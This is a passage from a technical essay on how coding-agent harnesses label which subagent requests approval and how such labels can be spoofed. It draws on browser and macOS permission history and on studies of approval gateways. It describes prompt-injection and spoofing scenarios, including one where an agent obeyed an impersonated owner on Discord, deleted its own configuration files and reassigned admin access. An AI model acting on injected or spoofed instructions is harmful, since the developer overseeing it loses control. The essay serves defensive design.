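| Codex in the terminal | Code of 27 February 2026; later documentation agrees on the label and `o` | Nickname and kind, unless the thread is on the screen | Not on the label; always the main agent by default | `o` opens the thread | Server named for its own questions; author of a reason not stated | Account or key not stated |
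| Cursor | 3.7.19 | Not stated; button in three places | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Codex App Server | 2026, undated | Thread identifier | Can be reconstructed | Can be looked up in part | Optional reason, no author | Extra sandbox access, experimental |
| Agent Client Protocol | Draft for version 2, 2 July 2026 | Session identifier only | No field | No field | Title and description, no author | No field |
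| Model Context Protocol, elicitation | July 2026 | Server only, not the agent | Outside the rule | Outside the rule | The server, which the program must identify | Outside the rule |

The authority column is the emptiest. Its closest thing to an entry is Codex's experimental field for extra sandbox access, which lets an editor show that a command needs files outside its usual limits. That is useful, but it would not help with the confused deputy. None of these sources describes a prompt that would show that the `scp` upload uses the developer's own login key. A harness often can't determine this in advance, because `scp` chooses the key after it starts.

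Claude Code and Codex both send the person to the agent's transcript to see the inputs behind a request. This works if the person has time to read the transcript and it contains whatever influenced the request. A developer who opened `deployer`'s thread might find nothing suspicious if the main agent had read a hostile page. To find that page, they would have to follow the lineage up to the parent agent and read its conversation too.

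## Which name to show: the child, the parent or both

Claude Code and Codex label a background agent's prompt with the name of the agent that made the request. Web browsers and macOS were attributing requests long before AI agents existed, but browsers often name the website that embeds the requesting page, and macOS often names the program that launched the requesting program. Some of their reasons for doing this could apply to agents too.

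### Browsers: the site around the frame

A web page can contain a frame that displays a page from a different site (programmers call it an iframe). Suppose `shop.example` shows its branches on a map from `maps.example`, and the map wants the visitor's location. In early 2018, Chrome's prompt still named the site in the frame, here `maps.example`. But according to Chromium's *Deprecating Permissions in Cross-Origin Iframes*, a page from the open-source project behind Chrome, such prompts often appeared to come from the outer site. People could therefore give their location to an advertiser while believing that they were giving it to the shop. (The page cites no study of how often this happened.)

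Chrome's developers changed the rule in two steps. From version 64, a frame from another site could no longer ask for the location, camera or microphone unless the outer page allowed it. The shop's programmer can allow location requests by adding `allow="geolocation"` to the frame. Without that attribute, the request fails much as if the visitor had refused. Khoury (2018) then proposed in *Intent to implement* that people should decide only about the outer site. Chrome now asks whether `shop.example` may have the location, and the shop decides which of its frames may share it. One of Chromium's automated tests checks that the prompt names the outer site.

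The rule exists mainly because the visitor chose to go to the shop and may never have heard of the map company. It also avoids problems with saved answers. DuckDuckGo's *Site Permissions in Iframes*, a test page for browser developers, lists the problems that can arise when a browser saves an answer under the frame's site: unexpected dialogs, duplicate prompts and settings entries that people don't recognise.

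The drawback is that the prompt doesn't show the visitor that `maps.example` will receive the location. The shop's programmer can also write `allow="geolocation *"`, which extends the permission to any page that the frame later loads. Firefox handles this case differently. A test in Mozilla's code requires the prompt to name both sites if such a frame has moved to a site that the outer page's programmer didn't explicitly trust.

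### macOS: the responsible process

macOS asks the person before a program reads their calendar, records the screen or does various other private things. It first has to decide which program to name. In Qt's *The Curious Case of the Responsible Process*, a developer at Qt, which makes programming tools, wrote a small program called MyApp that tries to open the calendar. When he started it from the desktop, the dialog named MyApp. When he started the same program from iTerm, a terminal, the dialog said that iTerm wanted access, and macOS stored the answer under iTerm as well.

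macOS looks for what it calls the responsible process. Quinn, an Apple support engineer, explains in *TCC Permission Inheritance Failure* that the system generally follows the chain from child to parent, though a child can break the chain and macOS doesn't always follow it as one might expect. In Quinn's own test, an app got permission to monitor the keyboard and mouse and then moved that work to a child process. The child could do it without a new prompt.

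Showing the parent's name suits an application that ships with small helper programs. The person installed one application, and its makers also wrote the helpers, so separate prompts with unfamiliar names would be confusing. It suits a terminal such as iTerm much less well, because the terminal's makers don't control what people run in it. Qt's own code editor had the same problem because it launched its users' programs for testing. It had to include explanations for access to contacts, calendars and photos, even though it never needed that access itself. Qt eventually used a setting that lets a launcher disclaim responsibility for the programs it launches, so that each program's prompts show its own name.

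Attributing a child's request to its parent can remove the prompt altogether. Apple's Terminal is exempt from the permission that controls local network access. macOS treats Terminal as responsible for any tool run from it, as an Apple engineer explains in *Unclear working of Local Network Privacy feature on macOS Sequoia*, so the tool is exempt too.

Coding agents often run in a terminal, and macOS distinguishes between processes rather than agents, so only the harness can identify which agent sent a command. If a command from `docs-researcher` tried to open the calendar, the macOS permission dialog would probably name the terminal, and it would look the same for a command from `deployer`.

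### Who answers for a child agent?

The case for naming the parent agent is similar to the case for naming the top-level site in a browser prompt. The developer started the parent and has been talking to it, but may not be familiar with its children. The parent decided to delegate and wrote the task, so it is responsible if the task is badly written. It is also the agent that can change the plan if the developer refuses a request. And if people tend to attribute a prompt to whatever they were already looking at, as Chromium reported, naming the child might not help much.

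I think the analogy fails at delegation, though.

The shop's programmer writes `allow="geolocation"` in advance, for one frame and one kind of access. A parent agent that starts a child hands over a whole task and, by default in Claude Code, every tool available to subagents. That is closer to the `*` that Chromium tells programmers to use with care. The parent also can't vouch for its child as an application's makers can vouch for a helper they wrote, because it hasn't read the web pages the child has read.

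Responsibility is also a problem. A shop that passes its customers' locations to a dishonest partner can lose customers, but the main agent has nothing to lose, and the person who answers for its actions is usually the developer reading the prompt.

Showing the child's name lets the developer identify the task and conversation history that produced the request, and the risk depends on those. But the name may mean nothing to the developer, who may never have asked for a child agent or chosen its name. The name alone also doesn't show which agent gave the child its work.

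### The labels on the website example

The table shows what each rule would put on the upload prompt. In the last two rows, a child has started its own helper from Claude Code's built-in `general-purpose` type, and the helper proposes the upload.

| Agent that made the call | Main agent only | Immediate parent | Requester | Full lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `deployer` | `main` | `main` | `deployer` | `main > deployer` |
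| `test-runner` | `main` | `main` | `test-runner` | `main > test-runner` |
| `docs-researcher` | `main` | `main` | `docs-researcher` | `main > docs-researcher` |
| Helper of `deployer` | `main` | `deployer` | `general-purpose` | `main > deployer > general-purpose` |
| Helper of `docs-researcher` | `main` | `docs-researcher` | `general-purpose` | `main > docs-researcher > general-purpose` |

If the prompt shows only the main agent's name, the developer can't tell any of the five requests apart. If it shows only the immediate parent's name, the fourth request appears to come from `deployer`, which looks like the right agent to upload a website, and the developer can't see that the helper made it.

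The requester's name distinguishes the three children, which is enough for most sessions. It doesn't distinguish the two helpers, because both prompts would read `general-purpose`. Only the full lineage shows that one helper works for the agent that should be publishing the site, while the other works for an agent that has been reading strangers' web pages.

A full lineage can contain four names at Claude Code's default depth, and a narrow terminal may cut off the end, where the requester appears. Every lineage also begins with `main`, which adds no information. A shorter form would put the requester first and omit the main agent, as in `general-purpose, started by docs-researcher`. For a direct child of the main agent, the label would be just `docs-researcher`.

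Codex seems to have the data for such a label. *Codex.Protocol.SubAgentSource*, a page in the documentation of the third-party Codex SDK, lists a subagent's nickname, role, depth and parent thread among its metadata, although any of these can be empty.

A child agent sometimes works for an agent other than the one that started it. In Claude Code, a subagent can resume a finished subagent by sending it a message. Anthropic says that in an interactive session, the resumed subagent then reports to the agent that messaged it. If the main agent started `test-runner` and `deployer` later resumed it with a new job, the label `main > test-runner` would correctly show who started `test-runner` but leave out `deployer`, which wrote the instruction behind the approval request. The label would need to show that `test-runner` is now working for `deployer`.

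### Type, instance, nickname and identifier

A lineage is only as clear as the names in it, and "the agent's name" can refer to several things:

- The type is the definition that the harness built the agent from, such as `test-runner`. It suggests what the agent is for.
- The instance is one running agent, which is what "requester" refers to.
- The display nickname is a readable word, such as `Atlas`, that helps people tell instances apart.
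- The unique identifier is the string of characters that the harness uses to keep track of the instance.

Two running copies of `test-runner` share a type and can also share a lineage. An identifier would distinguish them, but few people will remember which one was `7f3a09c2`. A nickname is easier to remember but doesn't describe the job. Codex's combination of nickname and type, as in `Atlas [test-runner]`, makes sense because the nickname distinguishes the copies and the type describes their job.

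Showing an agent's type helps only if developers know what the type means. When OpenAI released subagents for Codex, Willison found it unclear in *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex* how the built-in type `worker` differed from `default`. A developer who sees `Atlas [worker]` on a prompt would have little idea what Atlas was meant to do.

OpenAI describes nicknames as "presentation-only", and Codex itself identifies a custom agent by its `name`. Nicknames may contain only unaccented letters, digits, spaces, hyphens and underscores, so they can't be confused with the agent's type, which appears in square brackets. But the rules don't tie a nickname to a job. `Atlas` could be a code reviewer in one session and a web researcher in the next, and a developer who remembers the first session may trust the wrong agent. A well-meaning user could also put `Security Review` in the list of nicknames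 for a general-purpose agent.

### How honest names become ambiguous

Deliberate imitation is a separate problem. The ordinary rules for naming agents can produce a misleading label even when everyone involved is careful.

Claude Code's built-in `Explore` agent can search and read code but can't use the tools that write and edit files. A custom agent with the same name replaces it, and Anthropic suggests doing this to run exploration on a cheaper model. A developer who follows the advice but forgets to list the tools gets an `Explore` that inherits the editing tools. Its prompts would presumably still show the name `Explore`, and a colleague who knows the built-in agent would assume it can't change anything. In Codex, too, a custom agent called `explorer` takes precedence over the built-in one.

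Two custom definitions can also share a name, in which case Claude Code uses the one in the project folder rather than the one in the developer's home folder. Suppose the developer has a personal `test-runner` that only runs tests, and a colleague adds a `test-runner` to the project that also uploads the reports. The label `test-runner` then refers to the colleague's version in this project and to the developer's own version in others. If several nested project folders define the name, Claude Code uses the definition closest to the working directory, so starting it from a different folder can change which agent the name refers to.

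If two files in the same folder of definitions have the same name, the one used depends on the order in which the file system returns them. Two colleagues with identical copies of the project might therefore get different agents. The built-in `/doctor` command reports these duplicates and suggests renaming or removing them.

An agent's definition can also change during a session. Claude Code detects an edited definition file within seconds and uses the new version the next time it starts that agent. Two `test-runner` agents, one started before the edit and one after, could then be running at the same time with different instructions.

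Long names are a simpler problem. In July 2026 Anthropic described an agent's name as lowercase letters and hyphens, and by November the documented limit was 256 characters. A name that long would not fit on one line of a prompt in most terminals, and two names that differ only near the end would look identical if their endings were cut off.

In a team, the lead's model chooses the teammates' names unless the person specifies them. Anthropic records a teammate's type only if the lead specified one, so a name such as `ux` may be the only description available, and it reflects what the lead expected the teammate to do. After finishing its first task, a teammate can pick up another from the shared list. If `ux` then takes on publishing the website, its name no longer describes its work.

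Claude Code already avoids one kind of name collision by putting the name of a plugin (an installable add-on) in front of its agents' names, as in `my-plugin:reviewer`. Other agents' names can't contain a colon. Similar prefixes would work for the two `test-runner` definitions, so a developer who saw `project:test-runner` or `personal:test-runner` in a prompt would know which version was asking.

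### Names that the person chooses

In his 2001 essay *Names*, the programmer Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn argued that a naming system can probably have only two of three properties: it is distributed, meaning that no central authority controls the names; it is secure, meaning that nobody can make a name lead to the wrong thing; and its names are easy for people to use. Readers came to call this Zooko's triangle. Wilcox-O'Hearn said he hadn't proved it.

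The triangle isn't much of an obstacle inside one harness, because the harness is a central authority that creates every agent and could give each one a readable name and refuse duplicates. Names collide in Claude Code and Codex because of design choices that their makers could change. The triangle matters more when agents from several companies post requests in one chat channel. Two harnesses may each have a `deployer`, and neither can stop the other from using the name.

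Petnames are one way around the triangle's limit. A petname is a private name that the user assigns, like an entry in a phone's contact list. Marc Stiegler wrote the main account in 2005, and *Security Usability of Petname Systems* (Ferdous, Jøsang and colleagues, 2009) turned it into a list of requirements. The computer keeps a unique identifier that is hard to forge, the user picks a petname for it, and within that user's system each petname matches exactly one identifier. No single name has all three properties, but the identifier and the petname together do.

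The effort of naming an agent is hard to justify if it runs for only a few minutes. Ferdous and colleagues require the user to assign every petname by an explicit action, and they expect that repeatedly choosing distinct names will be the heaviest mental load in the system. In the earlier invented example, a label saved 11.4 seconds per request. If the developer spent ten seconds naming an agent that asked for approval only once, the net saving would be 1.4 seconds.

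Experience outside AI supports the same conclusion. In *Petnames & Zooko's triangle*, ianG (2013) reported that a payment system built on petnames required names for too many things, which led to "addressbook explosion". Petnames also caused difficulty because they are private, so two people may use different names for the same thing. In a shared chat channel, a warning not to approve anything from `Scout` doesn't help a colleague who sees that agent listed as `Docs`.

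Petnames make more sense for things that last. A developer who defines `docs-researcher` has chosen a name they will recognise next month, though it belongs to the type and not to a single running agent. They could also name a teammate that will work all afternoon. For short-lived agents, Codex's approach is a reasonable compromise. The user can supply a list of nicknames once, and the harness assigns them.

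One of Ferdous and colleagues' requirements is that the interface make it obvious when something has no petname, which would take no effort from the developer. A harness could likewise mark any name the developer didn't choose, for example `ux (named by the lead agent)`. The developer would then know that `ux` is another model's description of the agent, and that it may be worth opening the transcript before relying on that name.

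## Who draws the prompt, and how a false label is kept out

A note such as `ux (named by the lead agent)` is useful only if the lead agent can't remove it or produce such notes itself. If the lead agent's model can print `deployer` in the same place and style as a real label, the developer has no good reason to believe real labels either. Both conditions depend on the program that draws the prompt.

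### From the Orange Book to the Windows consent screen

A trusted path is a channel between a person and trusted software that other software can neither imitate nor alter. It protects against programs that display a fake login screen to collect passwords, for example. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book, made it an official requirement in the 1980s. For its higher grades, the 1985 edition required a login channel that only the user could open. One grade further up, the channel also had to be impossible to mistake for any other.

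In Windows, the key combination Ctrl+Alt+Del goes straight to the operating system, so an ordinary program can't intercept it and put up its own login screen. When a program requests administrator rights, Windows by default dims the desktop and shows a consent prompt on a separate screen, where ordinary programs can neither draw nor click. The prompt names the program's publisher, which Windows takes from a digital signature. Without a valid signature, the prompt lists the publisher as "Unknown", whatever name the program uses.

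A program can still fill the ordinary desktop with a picture of the dimmed screen. Clicking "Yes" on the picture grants nothing, because Windows never receives the click, but the program can capture a password typed there. To guard against this, administrators can make Windows require Ctrl+Alt+Del before anyone enters a password.

Approval prompts for agents are similar in this respect. A "yes" to an imitation prompt printed by the model grants no permission, just like a "yes" to a question typed in the chat. A false label on or right next to a real prompt is more dangerous because the user's answer takes effect.

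A label that the requester can falsify may be worse than none. In the earlier invented example, correct labels reduced the expected time lost over 100 requests from 2,088 seconds to 948. If instead all the web-reading agent's harmful requests, and only those, appear under another agent's name, the developer spends about 294 seconds checking harmless requests and catches none of the harmful ones, for a total of 2,382 seconds.

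### Status and content in a web browser

Browser developers have dealt with this problem for decades, because a browser displays strangers' pages inside its own window. Ye and Smith (2002), in *Trusted Paths for Browsers*, call the page "content" and the browser's own information about it, such as the address, "status". Deception becomes possible when content can look like status. Let $S$ be everything the browser can show as status, $C$ everything a page can get onto the screen, and $p$ the way a person perceives it. In this notation, which simplifies theirs, the first requirement is

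$$p(S) \cap p(C) = \varnothing$$

The $p$ is there because two displays can differ by a few pixels and still look identical to a person. The second requirement is that the status is never empty, so that people can recognize an attempt to forge it. Codex's terminal prompt fails this requirement because it shows no label when the requester's thread is already on the screen.

Ye and Smith considered giving windows thick colored borders, orange for the browser's own windows and blue for those with page content. But a page could imitate any fixed mark, for example by including a picture of a window with an orange border. They rejected a secret phrase chosen by the user, partly because people might overlook text. In their prototype, the borders switched between two styles at random, all at about the same time. A page couldn't predict the switches, so the border of a pictured window wouldn't switch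 with the others. A small reference window always showed the current style.

Seven volunteers, two of them computer experts, then judged whether certificate windows were genuine:

| Border of the certificate window | Correct answer | Right without the reference window | Right with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange, never changing | Fake | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Orange, in step | Genuine | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
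| Blue, in step | Not from the browser | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Orange, out of step | Fake | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

Ye and Smith had explained the borders beforehand and asked people to watch each window for ten seconds. The tests with the reference window came second, so practice may account for much of the improvement. Still, the first row is discouraging for anyone designing a harness that marks its prompts with a color or a box, because only the two experts noticed when a border of the right color failed to change.

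The prototype also had a bug that put an orange border around every alert window, even when a web page had opened the alert and supplied the words. An approval prompt can mislead in the same way. The harness draws the frame and the label, but the reason shown inside may come from the model, and people who trust the frame may trust everything in it.

### Imitated, missing and ignored labels

Later studies tested how well people used the marks that browsers already had. For *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst showed 22 people 20 websites and asked which were fraudulent. Participants judged between 6 and 18 of the 19 scored sites correctly, averaging 11.6. A fake PayPal site that imitated the browser's own address bar and security signs fooled 81% of them. The most successful fake, a copy of a bank's site at `bankofthevvest.com` (with two v's), fooled 91%.

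The five people who looked only at the page, and never at the browser's frame around it, had the five lowest scores. Some participants who noticed the padlock icon trusted it more inside the page, where any site can put one, than in the frame. This suggests that some people will take the requesting agent's name from wherever they see it, including a sentence the model wrote. The participants knew that some of the sites were fake and were trying to spot them, so people busy with other work would probably do worse.

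Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2007), in *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*, tested a stronger label, the extended validation certificate, which confirms that a legally registered company runs a site. Internet Explorer 7 showed this with a green address bar. The 27 participants classified 12 sites each. One group had read about the green bar in the browser's help file, another saw it without an explanation, and a third never saw it.

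The green bar did not help either group detect the fakes. Participants judged windows that imitated the browser to be genuine 63% of the time, and the rate was the same when the imitation had the wrong color scheme. Only three people caught all three imitated windows. Two of them had tried features that the imitation lacked, and the third refused to trust any pop-up. A working control is harder to copy than a line of text, which is a modest advantage for Codex's `o` key, since it opens the requester's real conversation. But few people are likely to test a prompt this way.

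Reading the help file made people more likely to accept both real and fake sites. The file also described automatic warnings, and several participants concluded that a site without a warning must be safe. The warnings themselves seemed to work, since fake sites with slightly altered addresses fooled people 48% of the time without a warning and 11% with one. A harness could likewise add "has read 4 web pages" to the `docs-researcher` label. Developers might then assume that any agent without such a note is harmless, even if its parent had read the pages.

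In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007), 67 customers of one bank did routine tasks on its website while the researchers removed the browser's signs of a secure connection. Nobody withheld a password when these signs disappeared. The bank also showed each customer a picture they had chosen, to help them recognize the real site. When the picture was missing, 23 of the 25 people using their own accounts still entered their passwords.

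The last step replaced the password page with a full-page warning. Kirlappos and Sasse report in *Security Education against Phishing* that 53% of participants still tried to log in. That is a better result than for the missing signs, but the steps always came in the same order, and Schechter and colleagues caution against comparing them. For agents, the study is a reason to label every prompt. If people rarely notice a missing sign, a missing label is a poor way to tell them that the request comes from the agent on the screen, and an even poorer way to warn them that something is wrong.

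Even a correct label that is always present may have no effect. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton et al., 2019) reports an experiment in which Chrome hid the company name from a random subset of its users, whose behavior hardly changed on a wide range of measures. The researchers also surveyed more than 1,800 people in the US and UK, and none of the 14 designs they tried significantly changed how well people understood a login page's security or identity. The Register (2019) reported that 85% saw nothing wrong with a Google login page at the address `accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com`.

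Chrome then moved the company name out of the address bar and into a panel that opens with a click. Chromium's *EV UI Moving to Page Info* acknowledges that no single study proves such labels useless, but argues that the research as a whole justifies the change.

These results don't carry over directly to agents. A visitor can infer little about what a web page will do from a company's registered name, whereas `docs-researcher` describes a job that the developer may have assigned that morning. The prompt also interrupts the developer and requires an answer, while a visitor can use a website without looking at the address bar. A trusted path ensures that the requester's name on an approval prompt is genuine, but people may still not notice it.

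### Why terminals and chats are harder

An approval prompt in a terminal has no boundary like the one in a browser, where web pages can't draw in the strip at the top of the window. *Systematization and Project Roadmap*, a post on browser security by the student project Line of Trust, credits Eric Lawrence with naming this boundary the "Line of Death".

A terminal receives program output, the model's text and the harness's prompts as one stream of characters, with nothing to show who wrote which part. Some character sequences change the color, move the cursor or erase what is already on the screen. Programs can usually set even the window title.

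A harness that draws the whole screen can reserve a few lines for prompts, remove control sequences from everything the models and their commands produce, and confine that text to the rest of the screen. The terminal doesn't enforce this separation, so it depends on the harness's code being correct. The separation also disappears when another program takes over the terminal, or when the harness prints its prompts into the scrolling conversation.

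Approval prompts are easier to keep separate from the model's text in a code editor or desktop app, because the program can draw them in a panel where that text never appears. This doesn't help if a prompt arrives with the harness's and the model's words already mixed, as can happen in the free-text title in the draft Agent Client Protocol.

In a chat channel, a request appears as a message with a display name beside it, and many platforms let users change their display names at will. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) recounts a case from a study in which researchers tried to mislead agents. Someone changed their Discord display name to that of an agent's owner and opened a private channel. The agent accepted the name, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access.

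People can make the same mistake about agents. The platform also keeps a permanent identifier for each account, but if several agents post through one bot account, the identifier shows only that the bot posted the message, and the name `deployer` is just text in it. A harness could instead post its prompts from an account that no agent can use, in a channel where nobody else can write. That would give nearly the same protection as the strip at the top of a browser window, but it would separate the request from the conversation about it.

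The action and explanation shown in an approval prompt need protection as well as the agent's name. Researchers have shown that attackers can make the approval text in coding agents misleading.

### Drawing the prompt from the action

In an October 2026 study, Kodathala and colleagues ask when an approval should count as a second factor, like the code a bank sends to a customer's phone. They require that someone who controls the agent be unable to produce the approval, and that the approval apply to exactly the action that runs. The second requirement comes from European payment rules, under which a code is valid only for the amount and payee the customer saw.

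They divide these conditions into seven properties, of which "trusted rendering" is the most important for labels. Trusted code must work out everything on the prompt from the action itself, except for one area, marked as untrusted, that holds the agent's explanation. Two different actions must also never produce the same prompt.

To test the idea, they built a gateway, a program on a separate machine that every important action has to pass through. It displays each request as a card on the user's phone, following six rules:

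1. It puts values in quotation marks and shows their type, so that the word "true" and the logical value `true` look different.
2. It makes invisible characters visible, replaces long blank stretches with a count, and shortens long values, which the person can expand.
3. It lists argument names chosen by the agent in a separate section with the prefix `arg.`, so they can't pass for the card's own labels.
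4. It names every recipient, account, web address and file path in the title.
5. It flags any command that hands a piece of program code directly to an interpreter.
6. It collapses the agent's explanation by default and labels it untrusted.

The third rule is particularly useful for attribution. An agent that can name its own arguments could otherwise call one of them "Requester". With the prefix, the card would show `arg.Requester`, which clearly belongs to the action. For the website example, a card along these lines might look like this (the requester line is an addition to their design):

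```
RUN scp, sending "out.tar.gz" to "files.example.com:/incoming/"

Requester (from the harness): docs-researcher

Arguments
  arg.command: ["scp", "out.tar.gz", "files.example.com:/incoming/"]

Explanation by the agent (UNTRUSTED, may be false)   [show]
```

Their own card shows an agent number, such as `agent-0001`, on the same line as the user and the session. An "origin" line states whether a user's message set off the request. That claim comes from the agent, so the card adds "asserted by the agent, not verified". A prompt could treat other parts of the provenance record the same way. For instance, a parent's claim that the developer asked for an upload may be worth showing, but it shouldn't look as if the harness has checked it.

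### What ten agent runtimes do

Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten runtimes, the software that developers use to build and run agents. They tested nine of them, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, and read the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. They did not audit Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. One runtime had no approval feature and two others had two approval mechanisms each, so the counts below are of mechanisms rather than runtimes.

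The first test, binding, was whether the action that runs is the one the person approved. While the person decides, the pending action sits in storage, where other software may be able to change it. Of the eight measurable mechanisms, three prevented such changes, one did so only partly, and four did not. With one of those four, a developer could approve uploading an archive to `files.example.com` and the runtime could send it somewhere else.

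The gateway prevents this by reducing the request to a short code. It first writes the tool call in a standard form, $\Delta$, which includes the tool, the arguments, the user, the session and the agent. It then computes

$$h = H(\Delta)$$

where $H$ is a hash function, which in practice gives a different result if anything in $\Delta$ changes. The user's phone signs a message containing $h$, and the gateway runs only its stored copy of the request. Because $\Delta$ includes the agent's identifier, an approval given to `docs-researcher` would not be valid for the same command from `deployer`.

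The signed message also serves as a record that an outsider can check later. From reading the source code, the researchers concluded that none of the ten runtimes produces one. Most store an approval as a simple flag, so anyone with access to the storage could change it. However, a signature would prove only which request the phone approved, not what the person saw. The phone's security hardware signs the code without displaying it, so a malicious web page could show one card and obtain a signature for another.

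None of the seven mechanisms that could be tested for request floods limited the number of requests within one run. In five runtimes, a single model turn created 20 pending approvals. The gateway allows one pending card per session and three per user, and it locks out a requester after three refusals. With several agents, these limits depend on attributing each request to the right agent. If three child agents share a session, three refusals to `docs-researcher` could also stop `deployer`, and a harness that mislabeled their requests could lock out the wrong one.

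Almost every runtime left it to developers to draw the prompt. Only OpenClaw included a card that makes invisible characters visible and limits the length of the text. Careful developers can fill some of these gaps in their own programs, but the audit doesn't show how many do.

### Fifteen models as approvers

Some products already let a model approve actions in place of a person. To compare ways of presenting a request, Kodathala and colleagues gave 34 approval requests to 15 language models from nine vendors. Twenty-three were attacks, and the other 11 were near misses, harmless requests with something unusual about them, such as a large payment the user had asked for. Each model also saw the user's original request, word for word.

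The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's own description of the action, and 98% with the card. Every model improved, with individual rates rising from between 13% and 52% to between 90% and 100%. In one case, the agent was sending a report to the user's boss and its description left out a second recipient. All 15 models approved the action when they saw only the description and refused it with the card.

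The card also led the models to refuse 16% of the near misses, compared with none with the description. Most of these refusals occurred because the researchers had used placeholders such as `<report placeholder>` for the text of emails and files in the requests, and many models objected to sending a placeholder. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

The study included no human participants, so it doesn't show how often a developer would catch the same attacks. The researchers instead simulated people, using assumptions about how they decide. In a test with 609 pairs of a task and an attack, the agent always described the action falsely. For a simulated person who compared the card with the task, the card reduced successful attacks from 54% to 3%. For one who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, the card made no difference. The rate fell to 5% only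 when the explanation was removed.

The language models weren't fooled in this way, and removing the explanation from the card hardly changed their decisions. People might fall somewhere between the models and the simulated person who trusts the explanation. The five participants in Dhamija and colleagues' study who ignored the browser's frame behaved rather like that simulated person. If many developers do the same, a correct `docs-researcher` label won't help them when the text below it is about deployment, and it would be safer to hide that text until they ask for it.

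The models could also compare each card with the request the user had typed. A developer with several agents lacks this advantage, because a child agent's request has to fit the task its parent gave it, and the developer may never have seen that task. None of the experiments tested whether approvers used the agent's identifier, and all three `scp` requests would have produced nearly the same card.

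A simulated person who sometimes missed details eventually let an attack through in every trial without the gateway's limits on floods, and in 45% to 60% of trials with them. The simulation doesn't establish how habituation affects real people.

Showing the card on a phone gave no measurable benefit over showing it on the agent's own computer. This was almost inevitable, because the attacker couldn't tamper with the computer's display in any of the experiments. The result suggests that a developer can get much of the benefit from a well-drawn prompt without a second device, as long as the agent can't interfere with the program that draws it.

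### Consent integrity and the missing requester

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, arrived at a similar principle a few months earlier, in June. Weng calls it consent integrity and gives it four conditions:

1. A trusted program, which Weng calls the mediator, describes the action from the action itself and not from the agent's account of it.
2. The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go or whether files will be lost.
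3. The description and the answer travel over a trusted path, so the agent can't draw on the prompt, cover it or answer it.
4. Only the approved action runs.

The second condition can't be fully met, because no program can work out what every command will do. Weng therefore accepts a weaker version, in which the mediator marks anything it can't analyze as "uninspectable" and doesn't present it as safe.

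Weng's prototype includes the analysis, the description and the binding. It assumes that the trusted path exists and that every action goes through the mediator. On a public collection of 1,330 ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, it let 10.0% through without a warning. It marked 87.0% of 28,798 example normal commands as uninspectable, and each of those would need a prompt. A list of trusted programs reduces prompts, but every misuse that got through used a program on that list.

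All four conditions could hold for the upload without the developer learning which agent requested it, because a description $R(A)$ that depends only on the action $A$ is the same for all three child agents. To include the requester $r$, the prompt would have to show $R(A, r)$, and the approval would have to be valid only for that action by that requester.

A trustworthy source for $r$ is hard to find. Weng's mediator is outside the agent, which protects it from a compromised harness. It monitors what reaches the operating system, such as a program starting or a file changing, but like macOS, it can't distinguish the three uploads. The harness can, but Kodathala and colleagues assume an attacker may control the runtime and the computer it runs on. Their gateway issues a separate token for each session, which could identify child agents if each had its own session and couldn't read the others'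 tokens.

When a developer approves requests in the terminal where the agents run, the label is only as reliable as the harness. A model can't change the label just by writing text, provided the harness keeps that text separate from it. But if an agent has a shell and no sandbox, its commands usually run with the developer's permissions, which may be enough to edit the agent definitions, the harness's settings or even the harness program. Preventing agents from changing those files therefore protects the label as well as the computer.

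## Prompts that appear, change or vanish while the person is acting

An approval can go to the wrong agent even if the developer reads a genuine label, because the prompt can change before they press the key. This can happen without an attacker, since agents that share an interface ask for approval whenever they need it, often while the developer is typing.

### Clickjacking

In clickjacking, a hostile web page gets a person to click on one thing while the browser applies the click to another, such as a button that turns on the camera. Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues (2012), in *Clickjacking*, trace the many forms of this to a single cause, which is that the person acts out of context. They divide context into two parts:

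- Visual integrity means that the person can see everything that matters before acting, including the whole of the button and the true position of the pointer.
- Temporal integrity means that the person has had time to take in what is there. It fails when something changes after they have decided to click, since people need a few hundred milliseconds to react.

In February 2012 they tested simulated attacks and defenses on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Their analysis covers 2,064 participants, each of whom saw one combination of attack and defense. The table gives the main results.

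| Situation | Defense | People who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Camera dialog, no trick | None | 4 of 68 |
| Camera dialog, misleading pointer | None | 31 of 72 |
| Camera dialog, misleading pointer | Screen freezes when the real pointer comes near | 3 of 72 |
| Dialog appears during a double-click | None | 43 of 90 |
| Dialog appears during a double-click | Clicks ignored for 250 ms | 2 of 91 |
| Dialog appears during a double-click | Clicks ignored for 500 ms | 1 of 89 |
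| Dialog appears during a double-click | Pointer must leave the dialog and come back | 0 of 88 |

The double-click test most resembles an agent's prompt, because participants were already pressing a button when the dialog appeared. The figure of 43 out of 90 probably understates the problem, because for 31 of the 46 people who escaped by not clicking in time, the dialog took more than half a second to load.

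A third test used a fast clicking game with a $100 prize. Without a defense, 78 of 84 people clicked the target button the first time their pointer reached it. A combination of defenses, including a half-second wait after the pointer arrived, cut this to 3 of 73, but 45 of those 73 eventually clicked the button. Many people in the study moved the pointer around the button for several seconds before clicking, so they had evidently noticed it. A delay stops people from clicking before they have seen the button, but it doesn't stop them from seeing it and wrongly deciding to click.

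These pages were built to mislead, so the rates can't be applied to honest agents. The effect of the delay, though, depends mostly on human reaction time, which is the same in both settings.

Visual integrity can fail in a terminal because the window is too short to show a long command. Claude Code keeps a list of recently blocked calls that the person can still approve. According to Anthropic, since 30 October 2026 it has refused approval from that list for any call the person can't read in full. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a similar rule in a test version of Codex, where the person can't submit an answer to a multiple-choice question while the terminal is cutting off some of the choices.

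### Why browsers wait half a second

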